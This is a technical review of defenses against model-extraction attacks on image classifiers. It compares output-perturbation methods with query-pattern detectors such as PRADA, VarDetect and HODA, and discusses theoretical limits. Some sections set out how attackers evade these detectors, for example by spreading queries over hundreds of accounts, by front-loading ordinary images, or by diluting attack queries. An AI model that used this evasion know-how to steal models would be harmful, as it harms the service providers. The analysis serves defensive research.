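The lookup table gave the attacker an advantage that a real attacker wouldn't have. A complete table was too large to compute, so the researchers filled it with random samples from around the clean answers to the attacker's own queries. They point out that the attacker still doesn't know which sample belongs to which image, and that they spread the samples widely. This is a sound choice for testing ModelGuard-S, since the defense held up despite the attacker's advantage.

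It is weaker evidence that the older defenses fail. When Adaptive Misinformation flags a query, its answer comes almost entirely from a second network and reveals little about the clean one. A recovery using only such answers shouldn't restore all of the lost accuracy, but this one did, which suggests that the table supplied much of the missing information. The recovery method from Chen and colleagues' paper, which has no access to the true answers, lowered surrogate accuracy on CUB200 from 52.09% to 39.09% against Adaptive Misinformation. Against MAD, it raised accuracy from 49.90% to 60.94% on CUB200 and from 66.20% to 80.16% on Caltech256. The case against MAD and reverse sigmoid therefore doesn't depend on the table.

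The ranking of the two ModelGuard versions does depend on whether the attacks that use the table are included. Without them, the best result against ModelGuard-W was the plain hard-label score on all four datasets, 2 to 4 points lower than the best result against ModelGuard-S. ModelGuard-S is the better choice only if the provider expects attackers to find a recovery nearly as good as the one in this test. That is reasonable to expect when a defense is published, though these results didn't require anyone to show that attackers could do it.

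How much the table helps also depends on the source of the queries. With synthetic queries from JBDA's random-target variant, it raised the Caltech256 surrogate's accuracy against MAD from 8.48% to only 36.26%, compared with 63.16% without a defense. But KnockoffNets was the stronger attack in every case, so a sensible attacker would use that.

Older perturbations also look weak in other tests. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) reports that none of the perturbation-based defenses it covers consistently lowered surrogate accuracy across attacks, and that when surrogate accuracy did fall, the target model's accuracy usually fell too. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) reports that a surrogate can still learn from models protected by earlier defenses, including reverse sigmoid and MAD.

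### Noise that the learner can't average away

An attacker may not need a separate step to recover the original answers, because training averages over many answers. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, worked out which kinds of noise still work despite this averaging. They compare defenses that change the answers by the same average squared amount U, based on how large the surrogate's squared error must be after n queries. Their proofs assume that attackers and customers send the same kind of input, so the defense can't single out unusual queries as Adaptive Misinformation does.

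One of their theorems is about k-nearest neighbours, which predicts a value for an input by averaging the answers to the k most similar queries. The target is a function of d input variables with smoothness α, where α = 1 means its values change at most in proportion to the change in the input. The table gives the surrogate's error up to constant factors, with an example for d = 2, α = 1 and U = 0.01.

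| Defense | Order of the error | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−2α/d) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Independent noise | (U/n)^(2α/(d+2α)) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Constant shift | U | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Independent noise slows the attacker down, but the errors of neighbouring answers cancel out, so with enough queries the surrogate can become as accurate as the attacker wants. If the defense instead adds the same constant to every answer, the errors don't cancel, and the surrogate learns the shift along with the function. Wang and colleagues prove that against this attacker, no defense with the same U can beat the constant shift by more than a constant factor.

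A provider that knows the attacker fits polynomials can harm the surrogate much more. Wang and colleagues' Order Disguise adds a perturbation that looks like a polynomial of higher degree than the true function. The attacker then fits a polynomial of that higher degree, which predicts badly, and the surrogate's error can exceed U by a factor that grows without limit as the number of queries increases. In a simulation with a quadratic target, 20 queries were enough to copy the undefended function exactly. Order Disguise was the only one of the five defenses tested that harmed the attacker more than it harmed customers.

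A provider rarely knows the attacker's method. For the same smooth functions and an arbitrary learner, independent noise of variance σ² gives an error of order (σ²/n)^(2α/(d+2α)), the same order as for nearest neighbours. The provider can increase this error by correlating the noise across queries, so that the correlation between the noise in two answers k queries apart decays only as k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. This adds a term of order σ²·n^(−γ), because positively correlated errors average out slowly. In the example above, with γ = 0.2 and a million queries, the error is about 0.0007 instead of 0.0001.

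Independent noise has even less effect when the classifier returns hard labels. For a target that separates two classes with a linear boundary, the surrogate's error rate falls as 1/n without a defense, and still does if the provider flips each label independently with a fixed probability below one half. Giving customers the wrong class 20% of the time would therefore only multiply the number of queries the attacker needs by a constant. If the provider instead moves the boundary so that the same share of labels changes, the surrogate is left with an error of order U, however many queries it learns from.

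Wang and colleagues applied the idea to a detector of toxic comments, trained on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia. Without a defense, an attacker could train a surrogate with 85% accuracy using 1,000 queries. Randomly shuffling some of the probabilities and reverse sigmoid both barely hindered the attacker, and Adaptive Misinformation had a limited effect. Their defense, Misleading Shift, finds the class that dominates the attacker's queries, adds a constant δ to the logarithm of that class's probability in every answer, and then rescales the probabilities. With this defense, the surrogate assigned almost every comment to that class.

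The attacker in this experiment trained on the answers without modifying them. With δ = 2, a comment that the detector scores as 70% likely to be toxic is returned as 24%, but someone who knows δ can subtract it from the logarithm and rescale to recover the 70%. An attacker could also undo the constant shift in the theorems by estimating its size from a few inputs with known correct values. These shifts defeat a learner that averages, but because they are one-to-one, a recovery step undoes them completely.

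## How do detectors flag extraction queries, and when do they fail?

A detector doesn't alter the model's outputs, so an attacker's recovery step has nothing to undo. It gives each account a suspicion score based on its queries and flags the account when the score crosses a threshold. The provider can then block or investigate the account. A stricter threshold usually raises the detection rate (the share of attackers flagged), but it also raises the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate accounts flagged). Published detectors differ mainly in what their scores measure.

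### Distances between queries

PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distances between an account's queries. They expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to be close to normally distributed, as distances between random points in a bounded space are. Attacks such as JBDA use a fixed step size, so the same few distances recur and create sharp spikes in the distribution.

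For each new query, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier query that came from the same account and got the same class from the target model. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely data fit a normal distribution:

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ · d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)².

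Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ depend on the typical values in a sorted normal sample. W is at most 1, and a low value means the distances fit a normal distribution poorly. PRADA flags the account if W falls below the provider's threshold.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA flagged the JBDA attack after 120 queries and JBRAND after 130, with no false alarms. Both attacks start with 100 real images, so PRADA needed 20 synthetic images to detect JBDA and 30 to detect JBRAND. But the false-alarm test included only 15 simulated ordinary users of that classifier. Even if 18% of all users triggered false alarms, a sample of 15 would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

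A traffic-sign classifier was harder to protect. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, PRADA missed JBRAND. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries, but also flagged many simulated users who sent successive pictures of one sign from decreasing distances, as a self-driving car would. These pictures are close variants of one another, much like JBDA's queries. The published false-positive rate of 0.1% for this threshold excludes those users. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

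SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) looks for near-duplicate queries directly, using a neural network that measures how similar two images are. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that it can't catch KnockoffNets, whose queries are real photographs that don't resemble each other. PRADA can't catch it either. This is a serious gap because KnockoffNets is the stronger attack on most tasks.

### Distance from the training data

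Another approach is to compare an account's queries with the target model's training images. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced VarDetect, a detector that works this way. Comparing raw pixels would reveal little, so VarDetect first reduces each image to 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. These numbers give the image's position in a latent space.

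The provider trains the autoencoder to place the training images around one point in this space and noisy copies of them around another. The noisy copies stand in for attackers' queries, so the provider needs no examples of real attacks. Pal and colleagues found that synthetic images, slightly altered real images and unrelated photographs are placed closer to the noisy copies than ordinary queries are.

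VarDetect stores the last 100 queries from each account and compares their positions with those of the training images. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD(A, B) = ‖ mean of φ(a) over A − mean of φ(b) over B ‖,

where φ expands each position into a long list of features. Because of these extra features, the two means differ when the sets differ in spread or shape, even if they have the same centre. VarDetect raises an alarm when the discrepancy exceeds a threshold.

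Pal and colleagues chose not to judge queries one at a time. Ordinary customers send odd images too, and an alarm for every odd image would overwhelm the provider's security team. A single odd query is also harmless, since an attacker needs many queries to train a surrogate.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect's threshold on models that classified clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. The ordinary users in this test sent images from classes the model had never learned, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged every type of attacker and none of these users on all three tasks. At 0.25, it also flagged these users on two of the three tasks. At 1.0, it missed attackers who sent unrelated photographs, again on two tasks. The usable range is therefore narrow. Pal and colleagues chose 0.25 for their main experiments on blocking attackers, where the simulated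 ordinary users sent only familiar classes.

### HODA's hardness histogram

HODA, a detector by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures how late in training the target model settled on its label for each query. The label for a clear photo of a ship usually stops changing after a few epochs (passes through the training data), while the label for a blurred bird may still change near the end. Ordinary users send many images whose labels settle early, but attackers send very few.

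During training, the provider saves copies of the network, called checkpoints. Training lasted 100 epochs in the experiments. HODA-11 uses 11 checkpoints, saved after epochs 1, 10, 20 and so on to 100. HODA-5 uses five, saved after epochs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.

HODA runs every query through all the checkpoints. A query's hardness degree is the number of the first checkpoint, counting from 0, from which the label stays the same. Suppose the five checkpoints of HODA-5 label an image cat, dog, dog, dog, dog. The label stays the same from checkpoint 1 on, so the hardness is 1. An image labeled "dog" all five times has hardness 0, and one labeled cat, dog, cat, cat, dog has hardness 4. This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so HODA can compute the hardness of any customer's image.

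HODA counts how many of an account's queries have each hardness degree and divides by the total to get a histogram of shares. It then compares this histogram with that of normal images, meaning images from the same source as the training data. The measure is the Pearson distance,

PD(X, Y) = 1 − Cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y),

which is one minus the ordinary correlation between the two sets of shares. It is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 2 when they are exactly opposed. Here is an example with invented shares for HODA-5:

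| Queries | Hardness 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| Ordinary user | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Attacker | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

To set the threshold, the provider draws 40,000 random sequences of normal images, each as long as the batch of queries that HODA will check. The provider averages their histograms to get a reference, then sets the threshold to the largest distance between the reference and any one of the histograms. This requires no attack data. For HODA-5 on CIFAR-10 with 100 queries, the threshold was 0.044, which would flag the attacker in the example but not the ordinary user.

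HODA stores only the histogram, so HODA-11 needs 11 whole numbers per account, whereas PRADA and VarDetect have to keep the queries or their latent positions. HODA-11 needs more computation, however, because it runs every query through 11 checkpoints instead of one model. The checkpoints can run in parallel, so customers don't wait longer for an answer, but the provider needs more processors.

### Ten thousand attackers and ten thousand ordinary users

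Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 ordinary users and 10,000 attackers for each attack. Ordinary users sent images drawn at random from part of the target task's test set, while attackers sent images drawn from the 50,000 queries of a full attack. The table shows the detection rates for the CIFAR-10 model, with the source of the KnockoffNets queries in brackets.

| Detector | Queries per account | False-positive rate | JBDA | JBRAND | KnockoffNets (CIFAR-100) | KnockoffNets (TinyImageNet) |
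|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 96.7% | 94.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100% | 100% | 0.66% | 16.58% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 100% | 73.82% | 100% |
| HODA-5 | 100 | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 93.82% | 93.86% |
| HODA-11 | 50 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 99.92% | 99.73% |
| HODA-11 | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

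HODA-11 flagged every attacker after 100 queries, a tiny fraction of the number needed to train a good surrogate. It did the same on the CIFAR-100 model, and also flagged every KnockoffNets attacker on the pre-trained models for birds and everyday objects. All these results assume that each attacker uses a single account.

PRADA caught no attackers at 100 queries, but Juuti and colleagues designed it to start testing only after it has collected more than 100 distances, so it would not normally have begun by then. With 500 queries, it caught nearly all the attackers who used JBDA or JBRAND, but almost none who used KnockoffNets.

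VarDetect's low scores against KnockoffNets at 100 queries are partly due to the threshold. VarDetect has no procedure for choosing one, so Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used HODA's, which allows almost no false alarms. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary user, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.943 for the attackers with TinyImageNet images, so VarDetect could have caught many more of them by accepting more false alarms. It was 0.698 for those with CIFAR-100 images.

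### False alarms among a million accounts

Most accounts on a real service belong to ordinary users, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If a service had a million ordinary accounts and 100 attackers, a detector that caught every attacker and had HODA-11's false-positive rate of 0.02% would also flag 200 ordinary accounts. A third of the 300 flagged accounts would belong to attackers, and staff could check all 300 in 50 hours at ten minutes each.

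The 0.02% rate comes from 2 false alarms among 10,000 simulated users. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.07%, or roughly 24 to 720 false alarms on this service. The simulated users were also much more alike than real customers. Each sent 100 images drawn from the same pool of 6,000, so the average image appeared in the queries of about 167 users. Random draws from one collection vary much less than the queries of customers with different cameras and purposes would.

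In a second experiment in the same paper, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated another 10,000 ordinary users of the CIFAR-10 model. These users sent images from STL10, a dataset that has almost the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its photographs from ImageNet. The researchers removed the monkeys, the only class that CIFAR-10 lacks, so every remaining image belonged to a class the model had been trained on. HODA flagged 5.27% of these users.

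At that rate, the service with a million ordinary accounts would have 52,700 false alarms. Only one flagged account in 528 would belong to an attacker, and checking every flagged account at ten minutes each would take 8,800 hours, more than four years of full-time work. If the provider blocked flagged accounts automatically, it would lose one ordinary customer in 19 to stop 100 attackers.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues add that raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 would cut false alarms for STL10 users to almost zero while barely changing the detection rate. This means that these users' histograms lie well apart from the attackers'. But they could recommend 0.25 because they had already seen both groups. A provider following HODA's procedure, which uses only test images, would have chosen 0.154. Juuti and colleagues suggest setting PRADA's threshold during a trial period when only ordinary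 users query the service. HODA could do the same, provided that no attacker takes part in the trial.

The 0.02% false alarm rate applies to one batch of 100 queries, so a customer's risk of being wrongly flagged grows with the number of batches checked. If the provider checks every batch and the results are independent, a customer who sends 10,000 queries has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm. Among a million such customers, about 19,800 would be wrongly flagged.

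Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derive upper bounds on the detection rate that a broad class of detectors can reach at a given false-positive rate. These detectors compare queries over time to catch people searching for adversarial examples, so the bounds don't carry over directly to model extraction.

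### Do attackers' queries really look different?

VarDetect and HODA both rely on attackers' queries being unlike ordinary ones. So does *FDINet* (2023), which is based on the finding that the features of attackers' queries deviate from those of the training set. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced D-ADD in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*. Their stated "fundamental assumption" is that ordinary users' queries are, on the whole, more similar to the training data than attackers' queries are, and that the target model's internal features capture the difference.

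Attackers' queries are on the whole less like the training images than customers' queries are, but single queries often break this rule. A customer's badly lit photo of a cat may be less like the training images than an attacker's clear photo of a fox. To measure how often detectors confuse the two kinds of query, Mei and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 95% of ordinary queries would pass, then counted the share of attackers' queries that also passed. In the table, "confidence" is a simple detector that scores each query by the target model's highest probability, and ADD is their own detector.

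| Target model | Ordinary queries | Attacker's queries | Confidence | PRADA | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 5.26% | 95.64% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | USPS | FashionMNIST | 56.81% | 100.00% | 8.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.46% | 95.52% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.80% | 49.20% | 1.07% |

USPS contains handwritten digits from a different source than MNIST. When ordinary users send USPS digits, more than half of the attacker's pictures of clothing pass the confidence detector, although a person could easily tell clothing from digits. The figures are for a false-positive rate of 5%, about the same as HODA's rate for STL10 users.

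ADD performs better because it judges a group of recent queries from one account. For every class, the provider stores the mean μʳ and covariance matrix Σʳ of the target model's internal features for the training images. ADD computes the same statistics, μᵃ and Σᵃ, for the account's recent queries that the model put in that class, and measures the gap between them with the squared Fréchet distance,

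d = ‖μʳ − μᵃ‖² + tr[Σʳ + Σᵃ − 2(ΣʳΣᵃ)^(1/2)].

The first term compares the centres of the two groups, and the second compares their spreads. The account's score is the average of d over the classes it queried, weighted by the number of queries in each. Because ADD compares class by class, a customer who sends only threes and sevens doesn't look suspicious just for leaving out the other digits. Mei and colleagues found that a version that didn't separate the classes was very sensitive to missing ones.

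Grouping queries makes attackers easier to detect. Suppose a detector's scores for single queries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary users and on 1 for attackers. A threshold that passes 95% of ordinary queries also passes 74% of attackers' queries. If the detector averages 16 queries instead, the standard deviation falls to 0.25, and a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary users' groups passes only 0.9% of attackers' groups.

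But averaging makes any consistent difference easier to detect, including a harmless one. A customer whose camera shifts every score by 0.5 would trigger an alarm on 13% of single queries, but on 64% of groups of 16. This probably happened to the STL10 users under HODA, whose images differed slightly but consistently from CIFAR-10's. ADD handles such shifts better, perhaps because the features of a well-trained classifier depend more on what an image shows than on how it was taken. The window sizes in the table are 8 queries when ordinary users send the target's own test images and 16 when they send shifted ones. Mei and colleagues needed 256 for the CIFAR-100 model, and even then 11.11% of the attacker's groups of CIFAR-10 images went undetected.

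On the CIFAR-100 model, HODA flagged every STL10 user. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues count this as correct detection because they assume that only attackers send OOD images. But the detectors in these experiments recognise unusual images, and extraction is inferred from them, so a customer who tries the wrong kind of photo out of curiosity or by mistake would also be flagged.

The assumption is weaker still if the attacker has some normal images. In another test of HODA, simulated attackers had 1,000 normal images and mixed them into their queries in various proportions. HODA still caught nearly all of them once it had enough queries to examine, except for KnockoffNets attackers whose queries to the CIFAR-10 model were 90% normal images. It didn't reliably catch these attackers even with 4,000 queries, the most the researchers could test with the images they had, though they expect more queries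 to help.

When only one query in ten serves the attack, the attacker has to send ten times as many queries. Of 4,000 queries, 3,600 are normal images drawn from a set of 1,000, so each normal image appears 3.6 times on average. HODA would not detect this repetition because it stores no images, but a near-duplicate detector such as SEAT might. The false-positive rate in these tests was below 0.2%, so a million ordinary accounts could produce up to 2,000 false alarms.

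Pal and colleagues found a similar limit for VarDetect. On the clothing classifier, at the strict threshold of 0.25, it caught attackers who devoted 15% of their queries to the attack but missed those who devoted 5%. For PRADA, Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows the detector would need at least three to ten times as many additional queries to evade it. In these tests, detection increased the number of queries an attacker needed even when it didn't prevent theft.

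### What no efficient observer can guarantee

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no detector can be guaranteed to catch every possible attack on a certain class of models.

The theorem is about observational defenses, such as PRADA, VarDetect and HODA, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Karchmer calls such a defense complete if ordinary clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model.

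The result covers models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. Such a tree determines its output through a series of tests on the input, and its number of branches grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of input variables. If the subexponential Learning Parity with Noise assumption is true, no efficient observational defense for these models that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound.

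This assumption concerns the problem of finding a secret string of bits. The solver receives random selections of positions in the string and, for each selection, a bit indicating whether those positions contain an odd number of ones. Linear algebra finds the secret quickly if every bit is correct, but no fast method is known when a fixed share of them is wrong. The assumption is that even algorithms whose running time grows almost exponentially with the length of the string cannot find the secret in that case. Many cryptographers consider this plausible, but no one has proved it.

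Karchmer's proof uses Covert Learning, a technique that Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The proof shows that an attacker can learn from queries whose purpose no detector, however clever its statistical test, can recognise in a reasonable amount of time. The attacker doesn't need to adjust to the defense or even know how it works.

The theorem doesn't imply that HODA fails on CIFAR-10, or settle whether an equally undetectable attack exists for image classifiers. Small decision trees probably can't compute what an image classifier such as ResNet18 does. The proof also depends on how ordinary queries are distributed. Karchmer extends the technique to a wider range of product distributions, where the input variables are independent, but only for functions that depend on very few variables. The pixels in a photograph aren't independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar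 colours.

The theorem also does not rule out other kinds of defense. A provider could change its answers, as the perturbation-based defenses and EDM do, or give up completeness by limiting how much any customer may query the model. The theorem also does not apply to detectors that need an impractical amount of computation, though these would be of little use.

Karchmer also describes a route to provable security. If a defense is complete and sound, an attacker can learn no more than someone who sends ordinary queries. The model is then safe if it is hard to learn from ordinary examples, which is a standard question in learning theory. Image classifiers do not seem to meet this condition. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, the surrogate that outperformed its own target had learned from ordinary images. A detector that restricted attackers to ordinary images would not have stopped an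 attacker who had them.

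## Which leaves the attacker with a worse surrogate, EDM or a detector?

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compare HODA and EDM in an appendix to the HODA paper. Their table gives the accuracy of a KnockoffNets surrogate with and without each defense, using soft labels throughout.

| Target model | Defense | Attacker's images | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HODA | CIFAR-100 | 79.86% | 17.10% ± 2.61 |
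| | HODA | TinyImageNet | 78.86% | 17.77% ± 1.76 |
| | EDM | CIFAR-100 | 85.39% | 68.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | HODA | CIFAR-10 | 51.09% | 2.71% ± 0.38 |
| | HODA | TinyImageNet | 60.36% | 3.75% ± 0.52 |
| | EDM | CIFAR-10 | 53.04% | 41.16% |

In these results, HODA leaves the attacker with a much less accurate surrogate than EDM does, but each surrogate in the HODA rows learned from only 100 answers, compared with 50,000 in the EDM rows. The HODA surrogates do little better than guessing, which would score 10% and 1%, while the surrogate trained against EDM still classifies two in three CIFAR-10 images correctly.

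### What the 17% measures

HODA-11 had flagged every simulated attacker after 100 queries, so Sadeghzadeh and colleagues assumed no attacker would get more than 100 answers. For each experiment, they simulated ten attackers and gave each 100 images drawn at random from the 50,000 used in a full attack. They trained a surrogate on each set of answers and averaged the accuracies. The ± figures are the standard deviations of those ten accuracies.

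HODA did not alter any of those answers, so an undefended CIFAR-10 model that limited every account to 100 queries would give the attacker the same surrogate, with 17.10% accuracy. The detector's advantage is that ordinary customers can continue past 100 queries, which surrogate accuracy doesn't measure.

The score also assumes that the provider blocks a flagged account immediately, but HODA only raises an alarm. If nobody acts on it, the attacker finishes the attack and gets the same surrogate as with no defense, with 79.86% accuracy. At ten queries a second, all 50,000 queries take 83 minutes, so staff who review alarms the next morning would be too late. The figures in the table therefore require automatic blocking, which cuts off wrongly flagged customers before anyone reviews their case.

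The EDM figures come from the 2021 paper by Kariyappa and colleagues, who used a different network, a Wide ResNet, for both the target model and the surrogate. The difference in network matters less than the difference in queries. The two undefended CIFAR-10 surrogates differ in accuracy by 5.5 points and the two defended ones by 51.4, so the choice of network can account for only a small part of HODA's lead.

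Guo and colleagues later re-tested EDM using ResNet-18, as in the HODA paper, so their results are a better match for HODA's set-up. Their undefended surrogates scored within 0.4 points of HODA's, and EDM lowered surrogate accuracy by only 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100. Replacing the copied figures with these would make EDM look weaker, but the HODA surrogates still had 500 times fewer answers to learn from.

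### How many attackers the detector has to stop

Suppose the provider cuts off a share q of attackers after 100 queries and the rest finish undisturbed. On CIFAR-10, HODA takes 79.86 − 17.10 = 62.76 points from each attacker it stops and nothing from the others, so the average drop in surrogate accuracy is 62.76 · q. EDM takes 85.39 − 68.50 = 16.89 points from everyone. The two averages are equal when

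q = 16.89 / 62.76 = 0.27.

A detector that stops 27% of attackers therefore matches EDM's average drop in surrogate accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 11.88 / 48.38, or 25%. With EDM's results from the re-test, these percentages fall to 12% and 15%.

HODA's detection rates were far above all of these, but PRADA's and VarDetect's were below them. After 100 queries, PRADA had caught none of the attackers who sent CIFAR-100 images to the CIFAR-10 model, and VarDetect had caught fewer than 1%. A provider using either detector would have lowered average surrogate accuracy more by using EDM instead.

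Average accuracy doesn't show how each defense affects individual attackers. If 100 people attack the CIFAR-10 model and the detector stops 27, the other 73 each get a copy with 79.86% accuracy. With EDM, all 100 get a copy with 68.50% accuracy. Which defense is better for the provider depends on how accurate a copy must be for people to use it. If customers would switch to a cheaper service only at 75% accuracy or above, EDM stops all 100 attackers from getting a usable copy, while the detector stops 27. If customers would accept 65%, EDM stops none and the detector still stops 27.

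One successful theft may also do all the damage, because the thief can sell or publish the copy. The provider should then care about the best surrogate that any attacker obtains. If a detector independently misses each attacker with 1% probability, the chance that at least one of 100 attackers gets through is 63%. HODA-11 missed none of the 10,000 attackers in each simulation, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.03%, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 3%.

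However, a detector's misses are unlikely to be independent in practice. The simulated attackers in each experiment all drew from the same 50,000 images and used the same method. A real attacker who finds a way past the detector can reuse it and share it with others.

### Five hundred accounts

The most obvious way to evade HODA is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker spreads the queries over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. At 100 queries per account, 50,000 queries require 500 accounts. The attacker can also avoid alarms altogether by sending only 99 queries from each of 506 accounts, because HODA examines an account only when its hundredth query arrives. The attacker then trains on 50,000 unaltered answers, and surrogate accuracy returns to 79.86%.

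EDM selects a model based on the content of the image, so it gives the same answer whichever account sends the image. The attacker's surrogate stays at 68.50% accuracy.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and say that opening 500 accounts, each with its own email address or phone number, greatly increases the cost of the attack, but they don't estimate that cost. At ten cents per account, 506 accounts would cost about $51, and at $10 they would cost $5,060. Orekondy and colleagues estimate that a reasonable copy of one commercial service can cost as little as $30, so even the ten-cent accounts would more than double the cost of an attack like that, though an attacker may still pay it if the copy is worth enough.

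The provider can force an attacker to use more accounts by testing each account after fewer queries. After 50 queries, HODA-11 still caught more than 99% of KnockoffNets attackers on CIFAR-10 and about 90% on CIFAR-100. To stay below 50, an attacker would need 1,021 accounts with 49 queries each. *D-ADD* describes a detector that judges only the last few queries from each account (16 for the CIFAR-10 model), which raises the number of accounts to roughly 3,000. The paper says evasion takes thousands of accounts because KnockoffNets needs 6 million queries, but its own KnockoffNets attacks used at most 60,000. The claim still holds for the shortest window.

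An attacker who needs fewer queries also needs fewer accounts. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a pre-trained surrogate reached 71.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hard labels for only 1,000 CINIC-10 images. Eleven accounts would be enough to collect those labels.

### Linking the accounts

According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), most deployed defenses, including PRADA, SEAT and HODA, analyse one account at a time. The paper also lists ways to link related accounts. The detector FDINet tests pairs of customers for collusion. The paper that introduced the DAWN defense notes that query patterns and IP addresses can link Sybil accounts. Fraud investigators look for groups of accounts that act in lockstep and for new accounts that resemble banned ones.

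Any such method has to work across the whole service. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, too many for a provider to compare, so it would first have to narrow the search, for example to accounts that share a network address or a payment card. An attacker who knows this would pay for separate addresses and cards.

Pooling everyone's queries in one log would avoid the pairwise search, but *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that an extraction detector with such a log would leak information about other customers. If the detector reacts to near-duplicates across the whole service, anyone could test whether someone else had already sent a particular image by sending a similar one and watching for the reaction. For a service that classifies medical scans, this leak could be worse than a stolen model.

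Other researchers try to make the accounts less useful or make queries require more computation. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) protects encoders, models that return a long list of numbers describing an input instead of a class. It transforms the numbers differently for each account, so a Sybil attacker must learn to convert one account's answers into another's before combining them. *ADAGE* (2025) examines the same obstacle for models of graphs, and also suggests that a trusted third party could verify customers' identities. Per-account transformations don't carry over easily to a classifier, because its answer "cat" has to mean the same thing to every customer. Proof-of-work schemes, which *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists among existing defenses, require more computation per query without altering the answers. An attacker can't avoid that computation by opening more accounts, unless the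 amount required per query rises with an account's own history.

A provider can also screen queries without tracking accounts. *FlowGuard* (2026) proposes a filter for intrusion detection in energy systems that scores each query by its likelihood under a model of normal traffic, with no record of who sent it. The paper compares this filter with PRADA and FDINet when one client sends all the queries and when 100 clients share them. Splitting the queries can't affect a filter that ignores identity, but such a filter also loses the benefit of judging many queries together.

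### Both attackers adapt

A fair comparison has to let the attacker adapt to EDM as well. The next table uses figures from the original papers to compare the averaging attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, which takes 250,000 queries instead of 50,000, with ways of evading HODA.

| Attacker's situation | HODA, CIFAR-10 | EDM, CIFAR-10 | HODA, CIFAR-100 | EDM, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account, blocked when flagged | 17.10% | 68.50% | 2.71% | 41.16% |
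| One account, flagged but not blocked | 79.86% | 68.50% | 51.09% | 41.16% |
| 506 accounts with 99 queries each | 79.86% | 68.50% | 51.09% | 41.16% |
| Averages five answers per image | – | 63.89% | – | 50.98% |

On CIFAR-10, averaging doesn't help the attacker, so EDM still leaves them with a worse surrogate than a detector they have evaded. On CIFAR-100, the adapted attacks produce surrogates with almost the same accuracy, 51.09% against HODA and 50.98% against EDM. Getting round EDM takes 200,000 extra queries and getting round HODA takes 506 accounts, so HODA is cheaper to defeat if an account costs less than the fees for about 395 queries.

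An attacker could also evade HODA with a single account. As published, the algorithm by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tests an account once, when its query count reaches 100. An attacker who has 100 ordinary images could send those first, pass the test, and then use the same account for the entire attack. A provider could close this gap by testing every later batch too, but this would cause more false alarms.

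### The price that ordinary customers pay

EDM lowers benign accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model by 0.48 points, or about one correct answer in 200. A detector with automatic blocking does not change most customers' answers, but the few customers it wrongly blocks get none. The two defenses can be compared by the correct answers lost across all customers. If the provider blocks a share f of ordinary accounts, the loss on later queries is 94.36 · f percentage points, which equals EDM's 0.48 points when f is 0.51%.

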